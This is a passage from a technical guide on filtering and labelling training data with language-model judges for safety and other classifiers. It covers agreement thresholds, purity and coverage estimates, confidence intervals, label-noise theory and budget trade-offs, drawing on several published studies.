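2. For each possible threshold, compute coverage and purity on the sample, treating the human labels as correct.
3. Plot purity against coverage. A steep curve means that the agreement score separates right labels from wrong ones well, and a flat one means that stricter filtering only discards data.
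4. State an objective, such as the highest purity with at least 80% coverage, or the highest coverage with at least 95% purity.
5. Choose the threshold that meets the objective on one half of the sample, and measure its purity and coverage on the other half.

The last step is necessary because the threshold that looks best out of many does so partly by chance. Its purity on the examples used to choose it will tend to be higher than its purity on new examples.

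*Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (Huang, Pei and Wang, 2026) gives a thorough example from the payments company Mastercard. The task is to link the garbled shop name on a payment record to the right merchant. For each of 2,000 queries, a search returned about 20 candidates, and experts marked the acceptable ones. They found at least one for 1,304 queries and none for the other 696.

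Huang and colleagues had two open models, Muse Glimmer 30B and Gemma 4 31B, each pick a candidate for every query and state a confidence, or pick none. They labeled a query "match" if both models picked the same candidate with confidence at or above one threshold, and "no match" if neither model picked any candidate with confidence at or above a second threshold. They set all other queries aside for review.

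| Threshold for "match" | Threshold for "no match" | Coverage | Purity | Wrong "match" labels | Wrong "no match" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 89.7% | 96.77% | 12 | 46 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 89.7% | 96.82% | 11 | 46 |
| 0.86 | 0.86 | 84.8% | 94.64% | 5 | 86 |
| 0.86 | 0.80 | 81.7% | 96.88% | 5 | 46 |
| 0.86 | no such labels | 46.9% | 99.47% | 5 | 0 |

The paper's main example uses thresholds of 0.86 and 0.80, which keep 1,633 queries. Overall, 96.88% of the labels are correct, but the "no match" labels are less reliable, with 46 of 695 wrong (93.38% purity) compared with 5 of 938 "match" labels (99.47%).

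It also hides how little the higher "match" threshold achieves. Compared with using 0.70 for both, the higher threshold removes 7 wrong labels and 155 correct ones, which raises overall purity by only 0.11 percentage points and lowers coverage by 8 points. Using 0.70 for both looks like the better choice unless a wrong "match" is especially harmful.

The values 0.86 and 0.80 came from earlier work on the same outputs, so Huang and colleagues checked whether they gave the highest purity with at least 80% coverage. On all 2,000 queries, the thresholds that met this objective were 0.86 and 0.81. They then split the queries at random 200 times, chose thresholds on each half and tested them on the other. Purity averaged 96.93% on the half used to choose the thresholds and 96.79% on the other half, so choosing and testing on the same queries inflated purity by only 0.14 points on average. In individual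 splits, however, the difference ranged from about −1.6 to +1.8 points. A single split of a much smaller sample could mislead a developer considerably more.

Purity was stable across splits, but the splits led to 16 different pairs of thresholds, and the most common pair was selected only a third of the time. When the purity curve is this flat, thresholds should be chosen based on coverage or the errors in each class.

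Huang and colleagues also compared requiring two models to agree with using a single judge. At the same thresholds, each model alone reached about 95% purity, with coverage of 92.5% and 95%, and tuning its thresholds hardly helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone reached 96.57% purity with 99.2% coverage. Its purity was statistically indistinguishable from the pair's, and it kept 350 more queries. The pair ran on local hardware, which is an advantage with confidential payment data. A developer who doesn't need to run models locally should test a stronger teacher before accepting the loss of coverage from a strict filter.

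The researchers chose the two models and their prompts using the same 2,000 queries, so purity may be lower on new data. They did not train a student model, and there is no record of how well the experts agreed with each other.

### Separate thresholds for "harmful" and "harmless"

In the merchant study, raising the "match" threshold removes uncertain matches, while raising the "no match" threshold turns uncertain matches into "no match" labels, many of them wrong. Raising the second threshold from 0.80 to 0.86 added 64 such labels, of which 40 were errors. The 46 errors already present would remain at any threshold, and in 43 of those cases neither model had picked a candidate.

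"Harmless" resembles "no match" because it is the verdict a judge reaches when it finds no broken rule, including when it overlooks one. If two judges both miss a coded request for a weapon, they agree on "harmless". Developers can also create such errors themselves by treating every low-confidence "harmful" verdict as "harmless". A safer rule uses the teacher's probability of "harmful", p, and leaves a gap:

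- label the example "harmful" if p ≥ a;
- label it "harmless" if p ≤ b, where b is lower than a;
- drop it if p lies between b and a.

The developer can then choose a and b from separate purity curves. With votes, the developer can similarly require a different number for each label.

If the classes differ in size, they may need separate thresholds even when the teacher judges both equally well. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 prompts are harmful and 80,000 are harmless, and each of five independent judgments is right 85% of the time. A 3–2 vote for "harmless" is then right 96% of the time, but a 3–2 vote for "harmful" is right only 59% of the time, because there are four times as many harmless prompts to mislabel.

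| Votes required | Examples kept | Wrong "harmful" labels | Wrong "harmless" labels | Purity of "harmful" labels | Purity of "harmless" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for either label | 100,000 | 2,129 | 532 | 90.1% | 99.3% |
| 4 for either label | 83,744 | 178 | 45 | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 4 for "harmful", 3 for "harmless" | 95,285 | 178 | 532 | 98.9% | 99.3% |

The mixed rule brings purity close to 99% in both classes and discards fewer than 5,000 examples, while a uniform threshold of four votes discards more than 16,000. Real judges share some errors, so purity would be lower in both classes, and measuring the difference would require checking a sample.

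Safety judges can disagree much more often about one class than the other. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard and a judge based on a DeepSeek model checked 400 replies to harmful requests and agreed on 90.25% of them. The DeepSeek judge disagreed with 26 of Llama Guard's 62 "unsafe" labels, but only 13 of its 338 "safe" labels. A filter requiring agreement would therefore discard 42% of the "unsafe" examples and 4% of the "safe" ones, cutting the unsafe share of the data from 15.5% to 10%. To restore that share, the developer would have to generate more unsafe examples or require less agreement on them.

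The merchant results can't show which safety label will be less pure, since that depends on the teacher's errors. A teacher that reacts to alarming words will label some harmless requests "harmful", which trains the student to flag ordinary users. One that misses coded requests will label some violations "harmless", which trains the student to let violations through. Adjusting the student's own decision threshold later can shift the overall balance between false alarms and missed violations, but it won't correct a rule the student learned from wrong labels.

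### How many human labels to collect

A measured purity is only an estimate. If 190 of 200 sampled labels are correct, the estimate is 95%, but the true purity could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 97%. These limits come from the Wilson interval, which Huang and colleagues also used. With p̂ as the measured purity, n as the number of labels checked and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

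Larger samples narrow the range slowly. The costs below again assume 8.3 cents per label.

| Correct labels in the sample | 95% interval for purity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 190 of 200 | 91.0% to 97.3% | $17 |
| 475 of 500 | 92.7% to 96.6% | $42 |
| 1,900 of 2,000 | 94.0% to 95.9% | $166 |

Only the examples that pass the filter count towards n. If coverage is 44%, a sample of 200 from the whole pool contains about 88 kept examples, so the interval is wider. Each class also needs its own count. Even with 2,000 labelled queries, Huang and colleagues had an interval of 91.3% to 95.0% for the purity of "no match" labels.

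A stricter filter keeps a subset of what a looser one keeps, so to compare two thresholds, the developer only has to find out how many of the labels kept by the looser filter alone are wrong. In the pool with independent judgments, moving from three votes to four removes the 3–2 votes, which make up 16% of the examples. A random sample of 200 would contain only about 33 of them, so it is more efficient to label, say, 100 examples at each level of agreement and combine the results, weighting each level by its share of the pool.

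### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

The loosest threshold whose measured purity just reaches the target will have a true purity below the target roughly half the time, because the estimate is about as likely to be too high as too low. Methods with guarantees add a safety margin that depends on the sample size.

Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, analyse a method that commercial labelling services use. People label a small training set and a random validation sample. A model trained on the first set then assigns labels to the pool, with a confidence score for each. The method chooses the lowest confidence threshold t at which

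ê(t) + C · σ(t) ≤ ε,

where ê(t) is the error rate on validation examples above the threshold, σ(t) is the standard error of that estimate, C sets the width of the margin and ε is the highest acceptable error rate. It ignores thresholds with too few validation examples above them. Suppose ε is 5%, C is 1.64, and 6 of the 200 validation examples above a threshold are wrong. The error rate is 3% and its standard error is 1.2%, so the sum is just under 5% and the threshold passes. With 7 wrong it would fail.

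The method removes the examples it has labelled, has people label some of the rest, trains a new model and repeats, so even a weak model can label a lot of data correctly. In one demonstration, the two classes formed concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, so every linear classifier was wrong about half the time. The method still labelled nearly all the points with less than 1% error, because each new classifier was reliable in some region. The drawback is that it needs a lot of validation data. According to the theory, halving the permitted excess error takes about four times as many validation labels.

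Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, apply a stricter test to language-model judges. Suppose n labelled examples lie above a threshold and the judge is wrong on k of them. They compute an upper limit for its true error rate,

R⁺ = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ,

where Bin(n, R) is the number of errors in n examples if each is wrong with probability R, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. In the sample with 190 correct labels out of 200 and δ = 0.1, the upper limit is 7.6%. The developer can therefore claim a purity of at least 92.4%, with 90% confidence. To claim 95%, no more than 5 of the 200 labels could be wrong.

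The procedure starts at the strictest threshold and moves down until the upper limit on the error rate exceeds the permitted rate, then uses the last threshold that passed. Because the order is fixed in advance and the search ends at the first failure, testing many thresholds doesn't weaken the guarantee.

Jung and colleagues tested this on comparisons of two summaries, aiming for 90% agreement with the human majority. In each of 1,000 random splits, they used 500 labelled examples to set the threshold. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 0.9 met the target in 42% of the runs. Using the lowest threshold that reached 90% on the labelled examples, with no margin, met it in 47.5%. Their own method met it in 90.8%, in line with the 90% guarantee at δ = 0.1. It kept 55.7% of the comparisons, slightly fewer than the 57.7% kept by the threshold with no margin. The comparison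 isn't exact, because their method also used two cheaper judges and sent GPT-4 only the cases they were unsure about.

The guarantee holds for any reasonable confidence score, but a poor score leaves few examples above the threshold. To improve the score, Jung and colleagues prompted the judge five times, each time with example verdicts from a different human annotator, and averaged the probabilities. On one benchmark, this cut the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy from 22 to 10 percentage points. When they assigned the verdicts in the prompts at random, the gap was 11 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from varying the prompt, which any developer can do without records of individual annotators' verdicts.

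These methods depend on several assumptions:

- The labelled sample is random and comes from the same pool. A new labelling prompt, teacher or batch of generated examples requires a new sample.
- The human labels are correct. Vishwakarma and colleagues assume that people never make mistakes, while Jung and colleagues define the majority's view as correct. On borderline safety cases, neither is a safe assumption.
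- For Jung and colleagues' search, errors become more common as the threshold falls. Shared errors can reverse this. In the earlier example with 10% shared errors, unanimous labels were 87.1% pure and those with at least four votes 89.7%. With a target of 88%, the search would most likely fail at the first step and never reach the threshold that meets the target.

If no agreement threshold meets the target, not even unanimity, the developer knows that the teacher or its instructions need work.

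The guarantee also covers only the average over all kept examples, so a single category can fall below the target purity even when the average meets it. Certifying one category at 95% purity with δ = 0.1 takes at least 45 human labels, even if they all match the teacher's. A policy with 20 categories therefore needs at least 900 labels, and more if any of them disagree with the teacher's.

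## More examples or cleaner labels

A threshold that meets its purity target doesn't necessarily produce the best student. In the pool of 100,000 prompts with independent judgments, requiring all five votes to agree removes almost every wrong label but also more than half of the examples. A student can still learn well despite some wrong labels, because it learns from many similar examples and the correct labels usually outnumber the wrong ones. To choose a threshold, the developer needs to know how many extra examples make up for a given loss of label accuracy.

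### What a noisy label is worth

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) describes a model with two classes, in which each label is flipped at random with probability η, whatever the example is about. From a list of possible rules, the learner picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels.

Even the correct rule disagrees with a share η of the labels. A rule that misclassifies a share d of the inputs disagrees with a label in two situations: when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong. Its rate of disagreement is therefore

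d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

Randomly flipping a fraction η of the labels shrinks the measured gap between a flawed classifier and a perfect one from d to d(1 − 2η). For example, a classifier that is wrong on 10% of inputs disagrees with 10% of clean labels, while a perfect classifier disagrees with none. With 15% noise, they disagree with 22% and 15% of the labels, so the gap is 7 percentage points instead of 10.

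Chance variation in a measured rate falls with the square root of the sample size. A gap 0.7 times as wide therefore takes 1/0.7², or about twice, as many examples to detect with the same confidence. Turned round, n noisy examples are worth about

n(1 − 2η)²

clean ones. The same factor appears in Angluin and Laird's theorem. To choose among N rules and end up, with probability at least 1 − δ, with one that is wrong on no more than a share ε of inputs, it is enough to have

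m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples. Since this number is sufficient but not always necessary, the exchange rate is only a rule of thumb. It doesn't depend on having a finite list of rules, however. According to *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, roughly V/(εΔ²) examples suffice for an infinite family, where V measures the family's flexibility and Δ is the distance between the noise rate and one half. Because Δ = (1 − 2η)/2, noise has the same squared effect.

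Applied to the pool of 100,000 prompts with independent judgments, the rule gives these values:

| Labels | Examples kept | Noise rate | Worth in clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment each | 100,000 | 15% | 49,000 |
| Majority of five, keep everything | 100,000 | 2.7% | 89,600 |
| At least 4 of 5 agree | 83,744 | 0.27% | 82,900 |
| All 5 agree | 44,378 | 0.02% | 44,300 |

The unanimous set is less useful for training than the original pool with one label per prompt, even though it takes five times as many labelling calls. The majority vote works best because it keeps the prompts with 3–2 votes, which a threshold of four discards, and the majority label on those prompts is still correct 85% of the time.

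The formula also shows when to drop a group of examples. Let s = 1 − 2η for the rest of the training set and s′ be the same quantity for the group. Adding the group's m examples to the other n gives a set worth (ns + ms′)²/(n + m). When the group is small, adding it raises this value if s′ is more than half of s, or equivalently if the group's noise rate is below 0.25 + η/2. If the rest of the data is nearly clean, a group is worth keeping unless more than about a quarter of its labels are wrong. Examples with 3–2 votes have a noise rate of 15%, well below this threshold, so they are worth keeping.

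### Spending a fixed budget

The table above leaves out the cost of the extra votes. If the developer can afford only 100,000 labelling calls, five votes per example will cover 20,000 examples, equivalent to 17,900 clean ones, while single labels will cover all 100,000, equivalent to 49,000 clean ones.

Writing the examples also costs money. Suppose that writing one costs as much as w labelling calls. An example with k votes then costs w + k calls, and a budget of 100,000 calls buys the following amounts, again in clean examples:

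| Cost of writing one example | 1 vote each | 3 votes each | 5 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49,000 | 25,700 | 17,900 |
| 1 labelling call | 24,500 | 19,300 | 14,900 |
| 3 calls | 12,300 | 12,900 | 11,200 |
| 5 calls | 8,200 | 9,600 | 9,000 |
| 10 calls | 4,500 | 5,900 | 6,000 |

Five votes beat single labels only if writing an example costs more than about 3.8 times as much as a labelling call. Three votes beat both when writing an example costs between about 2.5 and 9.4 times as much as a call.

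If examples are free, labeling each one once is better than taking a majority vote of three labels, at any teacher accuracy above 50%. For the same number of labels, three votes per example leave a third as many examples, so voting would have to multiply 1 − 2η, where η is the teacher's error rate, by √3 (about 1.73) to break even. Voting can multiply it by at most 1.5.

Short prompts are probably cheap to generate, because a single call can read the policy once and return several prompts, while a labelling call has to read the policy and the text to return one word. Long conversations cost more to generate, and so do replies with their reasoning, particularly if the developer discards many drafts. The developer can't produce more real user messages, so once every message in a collection has a label, the remaining money can only go on better labels.

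*Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) proposes spreading a labelling budget unevenly, with one label for some examples and several for others. A developer can apply a simple version by asking the teacher twice and requesting a third vote only if the first two differ. This always gives the same label as a majority vote of three. Two independent judgments that are each 85% accurate differ 25.5% of the time, so the method takes 2.26 calls per example on average. It beats single labels once writing an example costs more than about 1.2 times as much as a labelling call.

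### Research on repeated labelling

Researchers first studied this trade-off for human crowdworkers. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) summarises three earlier results. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) found that the benefit of repeated labels depends on how much a new example costs compared with a label. Ipeirotis and colleagues (2014) found that repeated labels help only if the labellers' accuracy is below some threshold. Lin and colleagues (2014) argued that the complexity of the rules the classifier can represent also matters.

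Khetan and colleagues derive such a threshold themselves. For a fixed total number of labels, with r labels on each example, their upper limit on the classifier's additional error is proportional to

√r / (1 − 2β),

where β is the average probability still assigned to the wrong class after r judgments. For a single label, β = 2η(1 − η). With a labeller who is right 85% of the time, the expression is 2.04 for one label and 2.19 for three, so one label is better. At 80% accuracy it is 2.78 for one and 2.62 for three, and the order reverses. The two are equal at about 82.5%. The teacher in the running example is above this threshold, but not by much.

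This threshold is more favourable to repeated labels than Angluin and Laird's rule, under which single labels always win if examples are free. Both results are upper limits on error, so neither settles what an actual classifier will do. In Khetan and colleagues' experiments, one label per image was best even when the labellers were much less accurate than 82.5%:

- On ImageNet, they spent 1.2 million simulated labels on between one and nine labels per image. Single labels gave the lowest error.
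- On MS-COCO, they used real crowdworkers' labels and a budget of 35,000. Single labels again did best.
- On CIFAR-10, only a fifth of the simulated workers knew the answers and the others guessed. Their method still did best with one label per image, but a version of Dawid and Skene's method improved as the number of labels rose from one to five.

Their method trains a classifier on all the labels and then rates each worker by how often the worker agrees with the classifier. This could be useful with a panel of models, but it is of little use with a single teacher because there is no other labeler to compare it with. With a panel, each example would go to one model chosen at random, and comparing the models' labels with the trained classifier's predictions would show which models to trust.

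Whether more examples help also depends on how much the student has left to learn. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) varied the labelling budget for models that locate objects in images. On one dataset, performance soon levelled off as the number of labels grew, which suggests putting further effort into labelling the same images more than once. On another, where annotators often disagreed, more data continued to help. The benefit of adding synthetic prompts can level off early because the generator starts to produce repeats, as HarmAug's did before it reached 100,000 prompts.

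### When the errors are systematic

The exchange rate depends on errors being random. Angluin and Laird give an example in which the noise rate depends on the input. In one group, which makes up 10% of the data, 60% of the labels are wrong, and in the rest of the data 48% are wrong. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of all the labels, while a rule that gets the whole first group wrong disagrees with only 47.2%. A learner that picks the rule that best fits the labels will choose the wrong one, and more data will make that choice more certain.

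The same can happen at much lower noise rates. The earlier teacher is right 85% of the time overall but makes a shared error on 10% of prompts. If those prompts are all questions about how break-ins work, a student that applies the policy correctly disagrees with 15% of the teacher's single labels. A student that copies the misreading disagrees with only 5%, so training favours the copy. Five votes remove nearly all the other errors, which lowers the two rates to about 10.1% and 0.1%. The gap is still 10 points, so the student still learns to flag people who ask about break-ins.

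Voting is best at removing random mistakes, but a student can also average those out without any votes. Neither voting nor a larger training set helps if the teacher is usually wrong about a recognisable type of request. Voting can even make the labels worse. If each judgment of such requests is wrong 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of five will be wrong 68% of the time.

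Shared errors do less damage when they are scattered over unrelated prompts, because the student can't find a pattern in them. They act roughly like random noise, except that voting can't remove them. In the pool with 10% shared errors, a five-vote majority on every prompt would be worth about 63,500 clean examples instead of 89,600, and single labels would still be worth 49,000. Five votes would beat single labels only if writing an example cost more than about 12.5 labelling calls.

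### Hard examples, rare classes and memorised labels

The rule also assumes that a filter discards examples at random. But votes split more often on difficult prompts, which may be the most useful for training the student. The figures of 82,900 and 44,300 for the filtered sets are therefore probably too high.

Labels for a rare class can be much noisier than the overall noise rate suggests. In the earlier pool with 20,000 harmful and 80,000 harmless prompts, single labels mark 29,000 prompts as harmful, and 12,000 of those labels (41%) are wrong. The rule still favours single labels on a fixed budget, because 20,000 harmful prompts with one label each are worth 9,800 clean ones, while the 4,000 that five votes would cover are worth about 3,600. But the rule assumes that the student can recover the right boundary despite the 41% error rate. A developer can reduce the problem by generating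 the two classes in equal numbers or by collecting extra votes only for prompts that the teacher first labelled harmful.

Finally, the theory assumes that the learner finds the best-fitting rule, which real training may not do. Angluin and Laird prove that finding this rule can be computationally intractable even for very simple families of rules. A neural network that makes many passes over the same data can also memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging them out, and noise then does more harm than the formula implies. Fewer passes and a separate validation set with reliable labels reduce this risk.

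### Separating better labels from better texts

An older experiment comes closest to measuring how label quality compares with the quality of the examples. *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) trained students to detect summaries that contradict their source. The teacher was FLAN-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model. Ten researchers checked 100 of its labels, half from each class, and found 89 correct.

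An earlier dataset, Falsesum, contains summaries written by people, some of them edited to introduce errors. Its labels rest on the assumption that every edit did introduce one. The new dataset contains summaries written by models, which have natural errors, and the teacher labeled them. To separate the effect of the new summaries from that of the new labels, Gekhman and colleagues had the teacher relabel Falsesum's summaries. They also randomly flipped some of the teacher's labels on the new summaries so that they were about as accurate as Falsesum's. Every version had 100,000 synthetic examples and the same additional human-written data. The scores are AUROC multiplied by 100 and averaged over five test sets.

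| Summaries | Labels | Student with 11 billion parameters | Small student (T5-base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited human summaries | Falsesum's | 80.8 | 73.5 |
| Edited human summaries | Teacher's | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Model-written summaries | Teacher's, with random flips | 85.5 | 79.1 |
| Model-written summaries | Teacher's | 86.4 | 81.9 |

Better labels and more realistic texts helped about equally, and either one alone gave most of the total gain. On the model-written summaries, correcting the randomly flipped labels raised the large student's score by 0.9 points and the small student's by 2.8. A small safety classifier may therefore be more sensitive to label noise than results from larger students suggest. Random errors are also the easiest kind to average out, so real labelling mistakes could lower scores more.

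Filtering did not help in the same project. The teacher was correct 80% of the time when it labeled a summary consistent and 98% of the time when it labeled one inconsistent, so the researchers asked it to confirm only the "consistent" labels. This removed 15% of the data and raised label accuracy by about 5%, but the large student scored 86.0 with the filter and 86.4 without it.

The exchange rate helps to explain why. Raising label accuracy from 89% to 94% makes 100,000 examples worth 77,000 clean ones instead of 61,000, an increase of about 27%. Yet training on the full balanced set of about 951,000 examples, over nine times as many, raised the score by only 1.4 points. If each doubling of the data added the same amount, 27% more would add less than 0.2 points, too little to notice in a single comparison. The student was already near the point where more examples or slightly cleaner labels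 made little difference.

### Flipping labels in a data filter

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied a use of labels in which random errors don't average out. They wanted to keep medical knowledge, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, out of a language model. A classifier with 224 million parameters marked the medical tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, and the language model didn't learn from the marked tokens.

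The classifier was wrong on 11% of tokens when checked against the reference labels. The researchers flipped some of its decisions at random to raise that error rate. Flipping 5% of them, for instance, raises it to about 15%. They then trained language models with up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. They measured the filter's effectiveness by how much less computation a model trained on unfiltered text would need to match the filtered model's performance on medical text. A small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective, and further increases did progressively less damage.

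These flips affected the classifier's output, not its training labels. Each missed medical token went into the language model's training data, so the model learned some of what the researchers wanted to exclude. The result shows that label errors are damaging when a system acts on each label directly, as a deployed guard does with its own classifications, but it doesn't show that a safety classifier needs equally clean training labels.

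The same study also tested noisy training labels by having a 13-million-parameter classifier label data for the 224-million-parameter one. The larger classifier became more accurate than its teacher when the labels were for single tokens, but was consistently worse when they were for whole documents. The number of labels may explain the difference, since the full training set contained 8.2 million labelled tokens but only 128,000 documents. A safety classifier normally gets one label per prompt or reply, which is closer to the second case, so a developer can't count on the student becoming more accurate than its teacher.

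### When more data made a student worse

*Student-Guided Teacher Distillation for Efficient LLM Task Routing* (Wu, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small PayPal classifier that sorts user requests into 60 kinds of task. One version matched its teacher on 76.5% of 200 test requests. After further training on 2,218 synthetic requests that the teacher had scored, an order of magnitude more teacher-scored examples than before, agreement fell to 71.5%.

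The number of examples may not have caused the fall from 76.5% to 71.5%. With the same starting model and the same 2,218 requests, a single pass over the data at a low learning rate raised agreement to 77.5%, so the training method evidently mattered at least as much as the data. The test was also small. The fall amounts to 10 requests, and if the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 4.4 points, so chance could easily account for it. Agreement measures how closely the student imitates the teacher, so even a real drop wouldn't necessarily mean that the student had become less accurate.

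### How much to remove

Two experiments outside safety classification varied how much data a quality filter removed. Neither measured label agreement, but both show how much the result depends on what the filter discarded.

*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) adapted a language model to military subjects by training it on official documents. Quality filtering reduced these from about 121 million tokens to 107 million. Language models scored 15,000 passages for relevance and quality, and a small model learned from those scores to rate the rest. The researchers then compared three cut-offs.

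| Share of passages removed | Open-ended questions, score out of 100 | Multiple-choice questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 77.6% |
| Lowest-scoring 15% | 60.7 | 78.5% |
| Lowest-scoring 30% | 57.9 | 76.4% |

Removing 15% gave the best scores, and removing 30% gave lower scores than no filter at all. This would make sense if the worst passages were mostly junk and the next-worst still contained useful facts. But the differences are small. Removing 15% led to nine more correct answers than no filter on the 973 multiple-choice questions. Park and colleagues report only one score per setting, so the experiment doesn't show that 15% is a good choice in general.

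*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports removing many training examples without apparent harm. Customer-support staff at Airbnb annotated suggested answers and the documents behind them, and a language model filtered out annotations that conflicted with what the staff had done or with the instructions. The filter removed 14.3% of the examples for the models that find and rank documents, and the share of relevant documents among the top 75 results rose from 67.0% to 70.8%. It removed 34.5% of the examples for the model that writes answers. That model's citations improved, while helpfulness and factual correctness stayed about the same.

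The unfiltered scores for retrieval, ranking and citations are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for models trained on older, offline annotations, so the comparison may mix the effect of the filter with the effect of different data. Taken at face value, it suggests that a filter can safely remove a third of a training set if the examples it removes are actually wrong, which filtering out a fixed percentage does not ensure.

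### Deciding where to spend more

When a teacher is right about 85% of the time, there is a strong case for more examples if its errors are close to random, new examples cost little more than a label, and those examples cover requests the student hasn't seen. The developer should then label each example once or twice and drop only groups in which a large share of the labels are wrong. Keeping only examples with unanimous votes would waste most of the budget.

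Cleaning labels helps more than adding examples when useful new examples run out, either because the collection is fixed or because the generator repeats itself. Cleaner labels also matter more when each example is expensive to write, when harmful examples are rare, and when the student model is small. Errors in test labels need to be considered separately, because no training process averages them out.

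Neither purchase corrects a rule that the teacher misreads, so the developer should deal with that first.

A small experiment can replace much of this reasoning. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) describes a suitable design that uses 12,000 labels. One classifier trains on 12,000 examples with one label each and another on 4,000 examples with three. A third trains on 12,000 examples with reference labels, which shows how much the noise lowers performance in total. A developer with too few human labels for the third classifier can instead flip another 5% of the teacher's labels at random and retrain. If the student's score on human-labelled data barely changes, removing a similar amount of random noise is unlikely to help much either. Training on a quarter, a half and all of the examples shows whether more examples still improve the student. Each comparison needs several training runs and a test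 set large enough to detect a difference of one or two percentage points, which means several thousand examples for a classifier that is right about 90% of the time.

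## What to do with the examples on which judgments disagree

In the pool of 100,000 prompts with independent judgments, requiring at least four of five votes to agree rejects 16,256 prompts, and the majority label is correct for 13,818 of them. Losing these prompts matters because judgments don't split at random, so the rejected prompts differ from the rest in ways that affect what the student learns.

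### Which examples a filter drops

Under the earlier rule against helping someone get into another person's account without permission, a request that mentions a stolen password will probably get five votes for "harmful". But a user might write, "My sister gave me her password last year, but she has changed it since. How do I get into her email?" That could easily get a 3–2 vote, because the rule doesn't specify whether old permission still counts. A strict filter removes many such prompts, which leaves the student with few examples from which to learn where the boundary lies.

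Language models tend to disagree with each other on the same texts that people disagree on. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), thirteen language models and three doctoral students used the same written rules to label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Disagreement among the models was concentrated on texts that the students also disagreed on.

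Indirect or unusual wording also causes disagreement. Hakimi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that hate speech is harder to annotate when the bias is implied. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), two annotators disagreed on some texts because one didn't know an obscure offensive term. Models may also disagree on rare categories, since they have seen fewer examples of them. Qwen3Guard is worst at recognising copyright violations, which the Qwen team attributes to their rarity.

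The table below shows an invented pool in which one threshold, four votes out of five, treats two categories very differently.

| Category | Generated | Kept | Share of category kept | Share of pool before | Share of pool after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests for weapon instructions | 80,000 | 72,000 | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Requests about other people's accounts | 20,000 | 8,000 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
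| Total | 100,000 | 80,000 | 80% | | |

The harder category has lost half its share of the training data, even though the overall figure of 80% looks good. Independent judgments that are right 89% of the time on the easier category and 57% on the harder one would produce roughly these numbers. In that case, about 28% of the labels kept in the harder category would still be wrong, compared with 0.1% in the easier one. The developer could generate more account requests to replace the lost examples, but the new labels would be no more accurate.

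A filter can also discard good examples along with bad ones from the same source. *PACT* (2026) describes training data for medical diagnosis, with four synthetic dialogues for each patient record. If at least two of the four failed to match the recorded diagnosis, the researchers removed all four. This removed 957 records and their 3,828 dialogues, 1,587 (41%) of which had matched the diagnosis. The researchers acknowledge that the rule may favour clear cases.

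### Auditing the rejects

A developer can measure these effects by having people label a random sample of the rejected examples from each category, again without showing them the teacher's votes. For each example, the labelers record the correct label, or note that the policy doesn't settle the case or that the text makes no sense.

Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) report such an audit in *PADMÉ*, though for customer-service agents instead of safety data. They generated pairs of conversations in which one agent was told to do better than the other on a single criterion. The intended label marked that agent's conversation as the better one. Two language-model judges then checked each pair in turn, and either could reject it. For 150 pairs, three people also chose the better conversation, and their majority vote served as the correct label.

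The first judge rejected 36 pairs, of which only 14 (39%) had a correct intended label. Removing them raised the accuracy of the remaining labels from 73.3% to 84.2%. The second judge rejected 10 more pairs, 8 of which had a correct intended label, and removing those raised accuracy only to 84.6%.

Under the rule of thumb from the previous section, if about 15% of the kept labels are wrong, a small rejected group is worth restoring when fewer than about 33% of its labels are wrong. The first judge's rejects are far above that limit, with 61% wrong, and the second judge's are below it, with 20% wrong. But the samples are small, and the 95% interval for the share of wrong labels is 45% to 75% for the first group and 6% to 51% for the second. The second interval includes the 33% limit, so the case for restoring that group is weak. The reference is also uncertain, because the three people were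 unanimous on only about half of the 150 pairs.

The audit also shows how the filters changed the mix of data:

| Criterion | Pairs checked | Pairs kept by both judges | Correct labels among the rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | 50 | 42 (84%) | 6 of 8 |
| Resolving the customer's problem | 50 | 36 (72%) | 6 of 14 |
| Clear communication | 50 | 26 (52%) | 10 of 24 |

The criteria began with equal shares of the pairs, but after filtering, clear communication made up only a quarter. The kept pairs weren't noticeably easier for people, however. Annotators' average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.49 for all pairs and 1.51 for the kept ones. A filter can therefore distort the mix of categories without removing only the hard cases, so a developer should check for each effect separately.

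Chang and colleagues partly corrected the imbalance by generating a new pair whenever the judges rejected one, up to twice. This raised the total from 770 pairs to 1,000, of which 32% were in the clear communication category. Replacing rejected pairs preserves the size of each category but may make the examples easier, because a replacement can pass by being a clearer case than the original.

### Matching the treatment to the cause

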